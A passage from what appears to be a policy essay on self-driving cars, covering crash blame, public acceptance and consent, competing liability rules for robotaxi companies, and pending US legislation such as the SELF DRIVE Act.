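A rule that places blame on the nearest human can also end an inquiry too early. Joshua Brown died in Florida in May 2016 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a truck that was crossing the highway. Stilgoe's 2018 essay recounts that the highway patrol blamed the truck driver. NHTSA then concluded that Brown was also at fault, since he would have seen the truck if he had been looking. The NTSB examined the car's data more closely and found that Brown had kept his hands off the wheel for 37 of his 37.5 minutes on Autopilot,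 touching it eight times in response to warnings. That made it much harder to treat the crash as one man's lapse. Brown's Tesla was not a self-driving car, but an investigator who stopped after blaming the truck driver would have learned nothing about how people use a system like Autopilot.

Resistance can also be mostly uninformative. On June 27, 2026, a Waymo car turning off the Old Kent Road in London collided with a motorbike. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain...* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that many people who saw a photograph online took it as conclusive proof that the cars were dangerous. One photograph cannot show how often such crashes happen, or how often human drivers have them at the same junction. Other objections are informative, but not about safety. *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), a petition from the drivers' union IWGB, mentions safety and congestion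 but focuses mostly on jobs. The drivers know a good deal about who would lose from robotaxis, but their petition is not evidence about how safe the cars are.

An objection is therefore a reason to investigate and cannot stand in for the result. How much of this information a legal protection would suppress depends on its design:

- A cap on damages would leave lawsuits in place, along with the documents that courts can force a company to hand over.
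- A safe harbour might end many cases before the victim's lawyer saw the data.
- A no-fault fund that published its claims could reveal more than lawsuits do now, since companies often settle in secret, as Uber did with Elaine Herzberg's relatives.
- Preemption would remove a city's power to refuse the cars, and with it one of the company's reasons for answering a fire chief's questions.

### The model that Stilgoe and Cohen reject

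Officials who want the public to welcome self-driving cars often assume that the main obstacle is unfamiliarity. Stilgoe and Cohen (2021), in *Rejecting acceptance*, describe this as the dominant model of public engagement. In this model, a government or company makes people more aware of the technology, which leads them to accept it and then to use it.

The model is still common. *Social Perception of Autonomous Mobility*, a 2026 paper on Swiss public transport pilots, cites earlier research in which acceptance rose after trials because people got used to the technology and their anxieties turned out to be groundless. The 2025 study *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* concludes that developers and regulators must reduce the risk people perceive and increase their trust, though partly through real safety standards. Stilgoe and Mladenović recall a European Union official who told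 an expert group that its main objective was to increase public trust and acceptance, and who did not want it to discuss whether automation was desirable.

Stilgoe and Cohen think the model is wrong about the public because it treats people only as users, when they are also citizens. A survey of users measures whether they would ride in a robotaxi, but someone who never wants to ride in one may still have a view on whether it should wait outside a school, or whether the city should spend its money on buses. Under the model, a citizen who hears all the facts and still objects can only be counted as someone the campaign failed to persuade.

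They also object to the model's assumption that the technology is well defined. A self-driving vehicle could be a private car that circles the block to avoid a parking charge, a robotaxi, or a minibus serving a village that has lost its bus route. Someone might welcome the minibus and oppose the private car. Asking whether that person accepts "self-driving vehicles" presupposes that somebody has already chosen one of these.

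Instead of the model, Stilgoe and Cohen want governments to make decisions about new technologies "in dialogue" with the public. They conclude that public discussions can change established ideas about both the technology and the public, but only if policymakers are open to that. So they would judge the whole process of government rather than individual consultations. A reasonable test, which most publicity campaigns would fail, is whether a ministry or company ever changed its plans because of what people told it.

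It is less useful to a regulator who must approve or reject an application by a set date. Talking to people is also not enough to make a decision democratic. In *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) called public engagement a "necessary but insufficient" part of opening up science and its governance.

### The British public dialogue

Stilgoe and Cohen based their argument on two large exercises they had helped to run. One was a public dialogue for the British government, reported in *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019), where "CAV" stands for connected and automated vehicle. The research firm Traverse worked with UCL on 15 workshops between October and December 2018, three each in Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes. Recruiters sought a mix of people similar to the British population, and described the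 subject only as the future of transport to avoid attracting enthusiasts. In all, 158 people completed at least two sessions.

The participants questioned engineers, academics and officials, and voted with keypads at the end of each workshop. They also compared three imagined futures with the present. Each person was given a list of 33 considerations, such as road safety and affordability, picked the five that mattered most to them, and judged whether each future would be better or worse on those five. In three of the towns, some people tried the technology in a simulator, a slow pod or a car with a safety driver. Finally, groups wrote principles they wanted the government to follow.

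Most participants were positive about the likely effects on themselves and on society, but their support was conditional. McCool groups the conditions into six: the vehicles must be safe and secure; everyone must be able to benefit; the change must be good for society and for jobs; people must keep control over how they travel; there must be clear guidance on who is accountable; and new bodies should oversee the technology.

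Knowing that the vehicles would be safer on average was not enough for most participants. Most thought it more important to understand the new risks than whether road transport as a whole would become more or less safe. They disagreed about how safe the vehicles needed to be. They felt very strongly that manufacturers and programmers should be accountable for accidents, and a few feared that human drivers would be legally presumed at fault in any collision with a self-driving car.

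Some of the results favour the model that Stilgoe and Cohen reject. Insurance and accountability confused and worried many people at first. After specialists explained the law and said vehicle data would help show who was at fault, most became more comfortable. Riding in the slow pods also made people more positive about road safety. On most subjects, though, answers led to further questions, and after riding in a prototype, some people thought the technology had much further to go than they had assumed. Information reassured people when their worry had a factual answer, but it did much less for questions such as who would benefit.

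The dialogue is weaker evidence on consent. Groups in every town discussed how the vehicles would interact with pedestrians and cyclists, but this was never among the concerns that participants chose most often in the votes. Equipment failure, unexpected situations and hacking ranked higher. The organisers had planned to ask about the role of government in developing the technology, but gave that question a lower priority to make time for shared vehicles. Participants also set their conditions without believing they could refuse the vehicles, which they consistently felt would become normal whether they liked it or not.

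The findings come from 158 people, so they are illustrative and do not measure national opinion, as McCool acknowledges. Stilgoe did not want ministers to treat them as a verdict, and wrote soon after publication in *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions* that such exercises are neither an endorsement nor a veto.

### Whose rules count

Stilgoe and Mladenović argue that the debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has focused on the wrong rules. Philosophers and psychologists have spent years on how a car should choose between two victims. In 2018 a technology executive told one of the two writers that the question for regulators was "do we kill the nun or the baby?" Stilgoe and Mladenović think the focus on such choices distracts from the rules that control the technology from outside, and from older political questions about who wins,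 who loses, who decides and who pays.

The rules inside the car, which developers often call a "driving policy", are political too. A human driver decides how long to wait for an elderly man hovering at the kerb each time it happens. An engineer who sets that waiting time for every car in a fleet settles who goes first at thousands of crossings.

Letting public opinion decide such choices would not fully solve the problem. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, put 189 people through driving dilemmas in virtual reality and found them willing to swerve onto a sidewalk if that saved more lives. People on the sidewalk might disagree. Bergmann and colleagues also distinguish acceptance from acceptability. The difference matters for the consent argument, which began with people on whom others impose a risk, because a majority that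 votes to endanger a minority does not have the minority's consent.

London shows how hard it is to decide who should represent a street's users. Britain's national government permits tests there, and Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, has no say in them. The government also grants permits for driverless passenger services, but only with TfL's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants TfL to have full power over both, and Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, agrees. The public may disagree, since Chng, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility*, report that in dialogues with 945 people in 15 cities, participants in every city most trusted national governments to lead.

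TfL's power to withhold consent is also most open to the objection about vetoes. TfL has said it will publish guidance on how it will decide, but by October 2026 it had given no date. A company could not know what it had to prove, while the IWGB was already asking the mayor to refuse. If there is no agreed standard for "acceptable", any opponent can say that the cars have not met it yet.

### Conditions that someone can check

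The best reply to that objection is to break the word into conditions that a regulator can publish before anyone applies. These four cover most of what the advocates of acceptability ask for:

| Condition | What a regulator could check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Injuries per mile to pedestrians, cyclists and vehicle occupants, each compared with human drivers on the same roads | Total injuries fall but pedestrian injuries rise |
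| Predictable to others | Unplanned stops in traffic, sudden manoeuvres, and delays to buses and emergency vehicles | A car stops across a fire station's exit and waits for remote help |
| Answerable when wrong | A named company that accepts legal responsibility, hands over crash data by a deadline and can be reached at any hour | Police cannot find anyone able to move the car |
| Decided with public consent | Published criteria, a hearing for people who use the streets, written reasons and a date for review | Residents learn about the service after it has started |

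If the first two conditions use human drivers as the baseline, the cars do not have to be perfect, which answers much of the complaint about unequal treatment. The comparison has to use similar roads, since the London committee doubted that safety results from American cities would necessarily apply in London. An average can also hide a failure that human drivers do not have, such as the mass stalling of Baidu's cars in Wuhan, so a regulator should look at a fleet's worst day as well as its yearly rate.

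What counts as predictable may vary from place to place. Reed Mobility (2023) set out to design a process for developers and regulators to learn how a community wants self-driving vehicles to operate. Local preferences can refine the standard, but they make it harder for a company to use the same software everywhere, so a city should have to show that its streets need a different standard.

Being answerable includes explaining what happened, which a company may not be able to do fully. In the Brown case, the NTSB had enough data to tell that the Tesla had failed to detect the truck, but not why. A regulator can still insist on the recordings, a test that reproduces the failure and proof that a software change has fixed it. Stilgoe complained in a 2018 essay that competition leads companies to keep what they learn to themselves, and participants in the British dialogue wanted developers to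 share information. If companies had to publish their serious failures, rivals could use them to improve their own cars.

Of the four conditions, consent is the only one that measurement cannot replace. An elected authority might refuse a fleet that met the other three because it wanted to protect taxi drivers' jobs. A law could narrow that power by listing the permitted grounds for refusal, setting a deadline and allowing an appeal. But consent requires that a city be able to refuse, so some risk of a bad veto will remain. The law can at least require the authority to give its real reason, so that voters can judge whether protecting the jobs is worth the injuries.

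If the cars are safer than the drivers they would replace, waiting would also lead to deaths, according to RAND's figures. But the cars need not meet every condition before the first ride. A regulator could license 50 cars in a few districts and allow 500 if the results were good after six months. That would produce evidence that a longer wait without cars could not, and it might reduce the chance of the public backlash that Kalra feared. More people would still die if a safe fleet had to pause at every stage while officials argued. To limit such delays, the regulator could let the expansion go ahead automatically unless it found a specific failure by a set deadline.

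## The case for stricter company responsibility as the way to acceptance

Licensing a fleet in stages limits how many people it can hurt while it is new, but it doesn't help a pedestrian who is hurt. Supporters of the third view argue that a company that has to pay for the harm its cars cause will work harder to prevent it, and that people will put up with the cars more readily if they know who will pay. Participants in the British public dialogue similarly insisted that manufacturers and programmers be accountable for accidents.

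Lawyers and economists have proposed several very different rules based on this idea. The rules differ in when a company would have to pay and how much, and one would send the money to the government instead of the injured person.

### Treating the software as a driver

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose a fairly small change to existing law. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023), they ask legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver", so that an injured person can sue the manufacturer for a car's careless driving. Under the test in their *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, the car must take at least as much care as an attentive and unimpaired human driver would in similar circumstances. A car could be better than the average driver and still fail,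 since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

The man who broke his leg after stepping out between two parked vans would find this claim easier to bring than one for a defective product. He would have to show that a careful person would have slowed down beside the vans at dusk, which jurors can judge from their own driving. To prove a defect, he would have to argue about the software. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) explains one reason that is hard. One of the car's cameras may detect a pedestrian before another has him in view, and engineers have to decide how long the software should spend reconciling the two before it acts. A longer wait lowers the risk of a mistake but raises the risk of a collision. Cooper and Levy want better recordings and cheaper crash analysis, so that regulators and courts can tell a bad choice about timing from a bug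 or a broken sensor. Under the computer-driver rule, the man could win without knowing which of these caused the crash.

In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Koopman (2023) proposes keeping products liability for its traditional uses and applying the negligence rule to everyday crashes. Pedestrians would still receive less compensation if they had been careless themselves. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has a similar benchmark, the "careful and competent" human driver, which Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues describe in a report for the Department for Transport.

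Marchant and Lindor had complained that courts give a maker no credit for the crashes its cars prevent, but courts give human drivers no such credit either. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Even without that credit, a robotaxi company saves money on every crash its cars prevent.

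Holding a self-driving car to the standard of a human driver works less well when the car's faults are unlike a human's. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of robotaxis that are rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars. The law usually blames the driver behind, so the company pays nothing and has little financial reason to fix how its cars brake. Koopman and Widen want safety figures to include every crash, whoever was at fault. That would help a regulator, but the drivers who hit the robotaxis would still bear the cost.

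However, negligence may be closer to strict liability than it looks. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* cites a 1984 New South Wales Law Reform Commission report, which concluded that fault had lost much of its original meaning in motor accident cases because courts had stretched the idea so far. If courts stretch it as far for computer drivers, companies will pay for many crashes that a reasonably good human driver might also have had.

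### Blame and the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the person protects the reputations of the system and the company behind it.

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Uber crash, partly fits the description. She was partly to blame, since her job was to watch the road, but she alone was punished for a crash that Uber's engineers and managers had helped cause.

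A robotaxi has no operator in the driver's seat, but blame could fall on a passenger, a remote worker advising the car, or the pedestrian. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical car that runs a red light and kills someone on a crosswalk while its occupant sleeps in a reclining seat, as the manufacturer had encouraged him to do. The police arrest the occupant. If the law made the manufacturer responsible for the computer driver, the police would have no reason to arrest him.

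The problem is harder in cars that share the driving with a person. Koopman would require effective monitoring of the driver in these cars, and would expect the driver to intervene only when it was reasonable to think they would know they had to.

Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, wrote in *An alternative to specific regulations for robocars* (Robohub, 2016) that Volvo, Mercedes and Google had already accepted that they would pay for their cars' crashes. He saw little alternative, since few people would take a taxi if they had to pay for its crashes.

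Naming the company protects passengers and employees better than it protects pedestrians, whom its lawyers can still blame to reduce the compensation.

### Paying without proof of fault

Geistfeld (2017), in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, would give a good safety record much more weight than Koopman and Widen do. Under his proposal, a manufacturer could avoid liability for the design of its driving software if tests before sale showed that the car was at least twice as safe as conventional cars, and if it warned buyers about the remaining risk. Injured people could still sue a company that broke federal safety rules, or one whose design did not treat bystanders and customers equally. A cyclist would never see the warning, so the right to equal treatment matters more to her.

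Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two American law professors, think this threshold is too low. Forecasts at the time suggested that the cars would cut crashes by 80% or 90%. If so, every maker would pass easily and have little to fear from a lawsuit over a fault it could have fixed cheaply. Abraham and Rabin point out that a chainsaw's trigger guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one without a guard.

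Under a 2019 proposal called manufacturer enterprise responsibility, Congress would create a national fund to pay for any bodily injury arising from the operation of a self-driving car, whether or not the car was defective. The fund would cover medical costs apart from small co-payments, up to $1 million in lost wages, and up to $500,000 for pain from specified permanent or long-term injuries. Manufacturers would finance it, at first according to market share and later according to how many people their cars injured and how badly. Victims would give up the right to sue, except for punitive damages.

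Abraham and Rabin would make manufacturers, rather than owners, pay for crashes because only manufacturers control how the cars drive. Making a company pay even for unavoidable crashes also gives it a reason to look for ways of avoiding them, which a negligence rule does not.

They consider the objection that people in ordinary cars never agreed to ride in a self-driving one and so should keep their right to sue. They answer that these people would gain more than they lost, because they could claim for injuries that no lawsuit would cover. That is probably true of most victims, but less so of someone whose lost wages far exceed $1 million.

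The fund would not help anyone soon. Abraham and Rabin would start it only when about a quarter of all registered vehicles were highly automated, and would leave crashes to the courts until then. The United States still has only thousands of robotaxis. The fund would also not cover every injured pedestrian. Abraham and Rabin would exclude, for example, someone who steps directly in front of a car. They expected such cases to be rare, but the man between the vans might well have to argue about whether his was one of them.

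Kyle Logue, another law professor, goes further in a proposal that the Cato Institute published in summary. He would hold carmakers responsible for crashes involving all cars, including those that people drive. This would address the complaint that the law is harder on machines than on people, but it would require replacing all of American car-crash law.

### Damages paid to the state

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that once nearly all cars drive themselves, ordinary strict liability will do nothing to make them safer. Suppose two cars collide and the person in each suffers $25,000 of harm. Under strict liability, each side pays the other $25,000 and receives $25,000 for its own loss, so each ends up $25,000 worse off, just as it would with no liability. Because each side faces only half of the crash's $50,000 cost,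 people buy too little safety and travel too many miles.

Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, would therefore have each side pay its $25,000 to the state and also bear its own loss, so that each faces the full $50,000. If manufacturers made the payments, he expects they would recover the money by charging for each mile travelled, which would discourage the least valuable trips. The rule would allow no defences, and injured people would claim on their own insurance.

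He also thinks courts know too little to apply a fault rule well. A judge can hardly say whether a car's sensors should be able to detect black ice, or how much testing a new material needs. A company that pays for every crash has to work these things out for itself, including improvements no court would have thought of.

This reasoning fits collisions between cars much better than collisions with pedestrians. When a robotaxi hits the man between the vans, he suffers almost all the harm, and ordinary strict liability already makes the company liable for all of it. Shavell accepts that where one side causes the harm and the other suffers it, strict liability may work tolerably well if the company has a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a careless victim. The argument is also weaker when one company owns both cars, because it would have to compensate both passengers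 and so would bear the full $50,000 without any payment to the state.

Payments to the state would give both sides a reason to hide a crash, since together they could avoid paying anything. Shavell would rely on the cars' electronic records to prevent this. He is less convincing on compensation. He thinks insurance compensates people more cheaply than lawsuits do, but Abraham and Rabin note that few Americans have private insurance against a long-term loss of wages. And a pedestrian who learned that the company had paid the government $100,000 for his broken leg and paid him nothing would probably not think better of robotaxis.

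### Doubling the payment

Templeton's proposal in Robohub is meant to address public fear of self-driving cars. When a self-driving system was at fault, the company would owe twice what a human driver would owe for a similar crash, and the victim would receive all of it. Punitive damages would stay as they are. In return for the higher payments, companies would not face detailed safety regulations, which Templeton thought would hold back better designs.

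Templeton put the cost of human crashes at about 6 cents a mile, based on insurance premiums. A self-driving car would have to be twice as safe as a human driver to bring its doubled costs back to that level. At 6 cents, the 33.3 million miles that Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 would cost about $2 million at the human crash rate. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, doubling would raise that only to $4 million. A company of Waymo's size could easily afford this, but a small rival might struggle. Because of that danger, Templeton wanted the multiplier to shrink and then disappear, perhaps over a decade.

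### One crash under four rules

Suppose a robotaxi hits a pedestrian and causes $100,000 of harm, all of it to him, and the court finds him 30% at fault. The table shows what the company would pay if its car drove carelessly, and what it would pay if the car drove as well as a careful person but hit him anyway. It assumes that doubling applies after the 30% reduction, a point that Templeton does not discuss.

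| Rule | Company pays if the car was careless | Company pays if the car was careful | Result for the pedestrian, before his own insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence with comparative fault | $70,000 to him | Nothing | Loses $30,000 if the car was careless, $100,000 if it was careful |
| Strict liability with comparative fault | $70,000 to him | $70,000 to him | Loses $30,000 |
| Doubled liability | $140,000 to him | Nothing | Gains $40,000 if the car was careless, loses $100,000 if it was careful |
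| Shavell's rule | $100,000 to the state | $100,000 to the state | Loses $100,000 |

The result of the first rule depends on the state. *Automatorts* (Talley, 2019), a discussion draft by a Columbia law professor, lists Alabama, Maryland and Virginia among the few states that still follow contributory negligence. In those states, the pedestrian could get nothing even if the car was at fault.

Doubled damages apply only when the car was at fault, so they cost the company more than strict liability only if courts find its cars careless in more than half of crashes like this one. They are also a gamble for the pedestrian, who either gets more than he lost or has to pay for everything himself. Strict liability better reassures people that they will not be left with the bills.

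The rules also give companies different incentives to improve their cars. Suppose a software change would prevent one such crash a year at a cost of $90,000. The change is worth making because it prevents $100,000 of harm, but a company that owes $70,000 per crash would save money by not making it. Under Shavell's rule, the company would make the change. With doubled liability, a company that expected to lose in court would also make it, and would even pay $130,000 to prevent only $100,000 of harm.

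### If the company always pays

The 30% reduction looks harsh when the pedestrian has a broken leg and the company has a large fleet. Economists defend it because a pedestrian can often prevent a crash with less effort or expense than a company can.

Talley models a car company and a possible victim, each of whom can take precautions. The total cost of an encounter is the chance of a crash multiplied by the harm, plus what each side spends on care. If the company pays for every injury in full, the victim saves nothing by being careful, so in the model he takes no care. The company then spends more than it should on the car to make up for his lack of care.

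Suppose that walking to the crosswalk costs the man $10 worth of time and reduces his chance of a $100,000 injury from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. His expected harm falls from $50 to $10, so the walk is worth it. If the company would pay for everything, he has no financial reason to walk. If he must bear 30% of the loss whenever he crosses carelessly, crossing where he is costs him $15 on average, which is more than the $10 walk, so he walks. In Talley's model, strict liability can lead both sides to take the right amount of care as long as the company can use the victim's negligence as a defence. Some states do not allow that defence in products liability cases, and the draft singles out their rule as the risky one.

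*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) extends the analysis to whole streets of traffic. In its model, a lawmaker sets how much care the law expects of human drivers relative to self-driving cars. The manufacturer then decides how good its sensors will be, and the human drivers respond. The drivers took less care as the self-driving cars became safer. But in the main version of the model, crashes and total costs still fell as self-driving cars spread, because the cars' extra care outweighed the drop in the drivers' care.

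When Di and colleagues set the standard of care for human drivers at a fifth of the standard for self-driving cars, the humans always chose a low level of care. The roads stayed safe because the manufacturer compensated, but Di and colleagues warn that such a strict rule might stop the technology at the start. When they instead had the manufacturer give most weight to production costs, its cars drove less carefully than the humans did. Crashes then became more common as the cars' share of traffic rose to about 40%.

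The best rule in the model starts out tougher on human drivers and shifts more of the burden to self-driving cars as they become common. Once more than half the vehicles drive themselves, the law should expect less care from humans than from the cars. Templeton's plan has the opposite timing, with extra liability that is heaviest at the start and then fades. He wants to win public trust early, whereas Di and colleagues minimise total costs, and public opinion plays no part in most of their model. Their numbers come from simulations with invented values and include only drivers, so they don't show how a pedestrian would behave.

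Compensation seems unlikely to make pedestrians reckless. Talley's model assumes that a $100,000 payment fully makes up for a broken leg, which few people would accept. Few pedestrians know which liability rule applies on their street. Someone who steps in front of a robotaxi is probably relying on it to brake, and would rely on that under any of the four rules. If people do exploit the cars' caution, the caution itself is a more likely cause than the compensation, so cutting payments to injured people would be a poor way to stop them.

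The worry is more serious for minor injuries and damaged property, where money comes closer to making up for the loss. With doubled liability, someone with a bruised arm could gain more than they lost, which might tempt a few people to stage collisions, although the car's cameras would make that risky. A sensible compromise would be to reduce compensation only for serious carelessness. Abraham and Rabin suggest a similar rule for drivers of ordinary cars who collide with a self-driving one. They would exclude an injury from compensation only when the driver was egregiously negligent and the self-driving car had very little to do with the crash.

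### From payment to acceptance

Supporters of stricter responsibility mostly predict that it will make the cars more acceptable, but they have not measured whether it does. Koopman and Widen think the public is unlikely to welcome cars that kill people through traffic violations that nobody would excuse in a competent human driver, even if total deaths fall. Templeton expects people to be reassured by knowing that the makers are held to a higher standard. Both predictions are plausible, and the British dialogue gives them some support, but its participants were saying what they wanted from a future law rather than reacting to one that had already paid anyone.

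The Uber case suggests that paying quickly may not be enough to build trust. Uber's quick settlement with Elaine Herzberg's relatives did not restore its permission to test in Arizona, and because the terms were secret, the public could not tell from them what the company had accepted responsibility for. A rule that made companies pay promptly and publish what they paid and why would have a better chance.

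Companies may already have a stronger reason to be careful than any of these rules would give them. Di and colleagues suggest that, early on, a crash may harm a manufacturer more through lost public support than through payments to victims. That would apply most to a company as well known as Waymo and much less to a small, little-known operator, for which the liability rule could matter a great deal.

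Stricter liability also does little about everyday complaints. A bus passenger stuck for ten minutes behind a stalled robotaxi has no injury to claim for, and neither does a firefighter who has to drive around it.

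## What existing and proposed laws do

No legal system described below exempts self-driving car companies from paying the people their cars injure. Most make somebody legally responsible for the car, such as its owner, maker or insurer, and let a public body decide whether it may operate. The measures that would protect companies are mostly American, and nearly all of those are still bills.

A law can name who is liable for a claim or penalty. It can also shelter self-driving cars by making claims harder to win or worth less, or by taking away somebody's power to stop the cars. Britain's rule that the car's insurer pays the victim first only names a payer, because the insurer can still recover the money from the manufacturer. A federal law that stopped American states from banning the cars would shelter them even if every victim could still sue. Many laws do both. German law, for example,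 makes the car's keeper pay without proof of fault but caps the total.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated how companies build cars, while states regulate who may drive them and how. Self-driving software is part of the car and also does the driver's job, so both levels of government have a claim to regulate it. No federal safety standard yet covers how the software drives, and states have been writing their own rules.

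The main federal proposal for passenger cars is the SELF DRIVE Act, which Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced on February 5, 2026. Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) reproduces the text. Before selling a self-driving car or putting one into interstate commerce, a company would need a safety case, a document that uses evidence and argument to support the company's conclusion that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. In it, the company would have to explain how the car detects pedestrians and cyclists, responds to emergency vehicles and school buses, obeys state and local traffic laws, and stops safely when it cannot continue.

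No regulator would have to approve the safety case first. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the company would certify its own work, as carmakers already do for ordinary cars, and give NHTSA the safety case if asked.

In return, no state or city could keep a law that "prohibits in whole or in part" the manufacture, sale, import or introduction into interstate commerce of a self-driving car with a safety case. States and cities would keep their powers over traffic laws, vehicle registration, safety inspections, congestion, insurance, consumer protection and the environment.

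It is unclear whether the clause would stop a city from banning robotaxis in its centre. The clause does not mention operating the cars, and Waymo runs its cars rather than selling them. The city could call its ban a traffic law or a congestion measure, but Waymo could reply that banning a car's operation in effect prohibits the car. Sepulveda's New York bill, which would require a human driver in every vehicle for hire, would raise the same dispute, and the courts would have to settle it.

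The bill would also stop states from requiring their own reports on serious crashes. Companies would instead report to a national database within 30 days of a crash or 10 days of learning about it, whichever came later. For five years, they would also report their mileage every quarter, which is needed to compare crash rates. State agencies could see the crash reports but could not disclose confidential business information. The definition of a serious crash includes any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist but not a car blocking a junction without hitting anyone, so a state could probably still require reports on blocked junctions.

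The bill gives companies very little protection from lawsuits. Meeting its requirements "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the law that judges have built up from past cases, which includes most negligence claims. The man who stepped out between two parked vans could still argue that a rival company's software would have slowed down.

Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12–11 in February to advance the bill. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against the draft, but still expected a deal between the parties. The committee had not reached one by June, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The bill's crash-reporting section was supposed to take effect on September 30,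 2026, a date that has already passed. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Bills that would limit lawsuits

Other members of Congress want to limit common-law liability. Federal law provides that meeting a vehicle safety standard "does not exempt" anyone from that liability. In May 2026, the Florida Republican Brian Mast proposed an amendment under which meeting a standard "exempts" a person from common-law liability "for failure to exceed such standard". One of the amendment's stated purposes is to relieve the burden that common-law suits place on interstate commerce (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026).

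The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) also published two narrower amendments from the same week, and none of the three is law. One, from Troy Nehls of Texas, would stop courts from awarding punitive damages when a vehicle met certain federal standards. The other would relieve certain vehicle owners of any duty to add equipment that federal standards did not require when the vehicle was new.

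On August 6, Deb Fischer and Cynthia Lummis in the Senate and Mike Flood in the House revived Mast's idea by introducing the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Its stated purpose is to prohibit common-law liability for failing to build or equip a vehicle beyond the applicable federal standards. Each chamber sent the bill to a committee. The sponsors were thinking mainly of trucks. One of them, David Rouzer, complains in *Congressman Flood Leads Bicameral Bill* (Office of Congressman Flood) that frivolous lawsuits raise shipping costs. But the bill's stated purpose covers motor vehicles in general, which would include robotaxis.

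At present the bill would do little to protect a robotaxi company in the case of the man between the vans. His complaint is about how the car drove, and no federal standard covers that, so the company could not show that it had met one. The bill would help mainly against claims about things the standards do cover, such as brakes or lights.

That could change if the SELF DRIVE Act passed too. The act would order NHTSA to turn the safety-case requirement into a formal safety standard by September 30, 2027. The act's clause preserving lawsuits does not mention this new standard, so the standard would fall under the general rule that Mast wanted to reverse. If Congress passed both measures as written, a company with a completed safety case might argue that nobody could sue it for failing to build a safer car. A judge might well reject that argument, since a duty to write a document is different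 from a duty to drive well. Congress could avoid the problem by adding one sentence to either bill.

A proposal to protect ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft from liability has got further. In May the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 35–30 for the amendment, which came from the California Republican Vincent Fong. According to *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook* (Short, 2026), injured passengers would usually have to hold the driver responsible, unless a court found the company grossly negligent or involved in crime. The amendment would also override state rules that treat the companies like bus operators. It is poorly suited to Waymo because a robotaxi has no driver to take over the company's liability. It might matter more to Uber when a customer uses its app to book a robotaxi that another company owns.

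### Driverless trucks and the transport bill

Fong's amendment is part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill that also contains the first federal framework for driverless trucks and buses. The committee approved the bill 62 to 2 on May 22. An earlier proposal, H.R. 4661, would have overridden state laws that require drivers in commercial vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026).

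According to Peters and colleagues, the trucking rules would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which a manufacturer must show that its vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. This test is more definite than the SELF DRIVE Act's "unreasonable" risk. A person would have to be on board when the vehicle carried hazardous materials or mainly children, and staff who monitor or drive the vehicles remotely would have to be in the United States. Existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws would extend to driverless trucks. A committee that included unions, police, insurers and safety advocates would recommend further rules, such as how many trucks one remote worker may look after.

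The House had not passed the bill by mid-November. Congress extended the current transport law until December 11, 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). Democrats then won the House in the midterm elections. Their likely committee chair, Rick Larsen, rejected calls to abandon the bill and said he would not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). The trucking rules had support from both parties, so they have a better chance of surviving than the ride-hailing shield, which passed by only five votes.

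### NHTSA's old rules and its planned tests

NHTSA can change many rules without Congress. On June 3, 2026, it published 14 final rules, mostly minor cleanup, that removed text it considered obsolete from the safety standards and related regulations. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) mentions changes to standards on roof strength and on how far a steering column may move in a crash. A proposal later that month matters more to robotaxis because it would stop requiring a brake pedal in cars that no human will ever drive. The agency is also reviewing the requirement for mirrors.

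In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said that cars would have to meet the same performance requirements as before under the plan, so a car without a brake pedal would still have to stop as well as one with a pedal. If NHTSA keeps to that, pedestrians would lose no protection. The change would help Tesla, which plans to run its Cybercab without traditional human controls.

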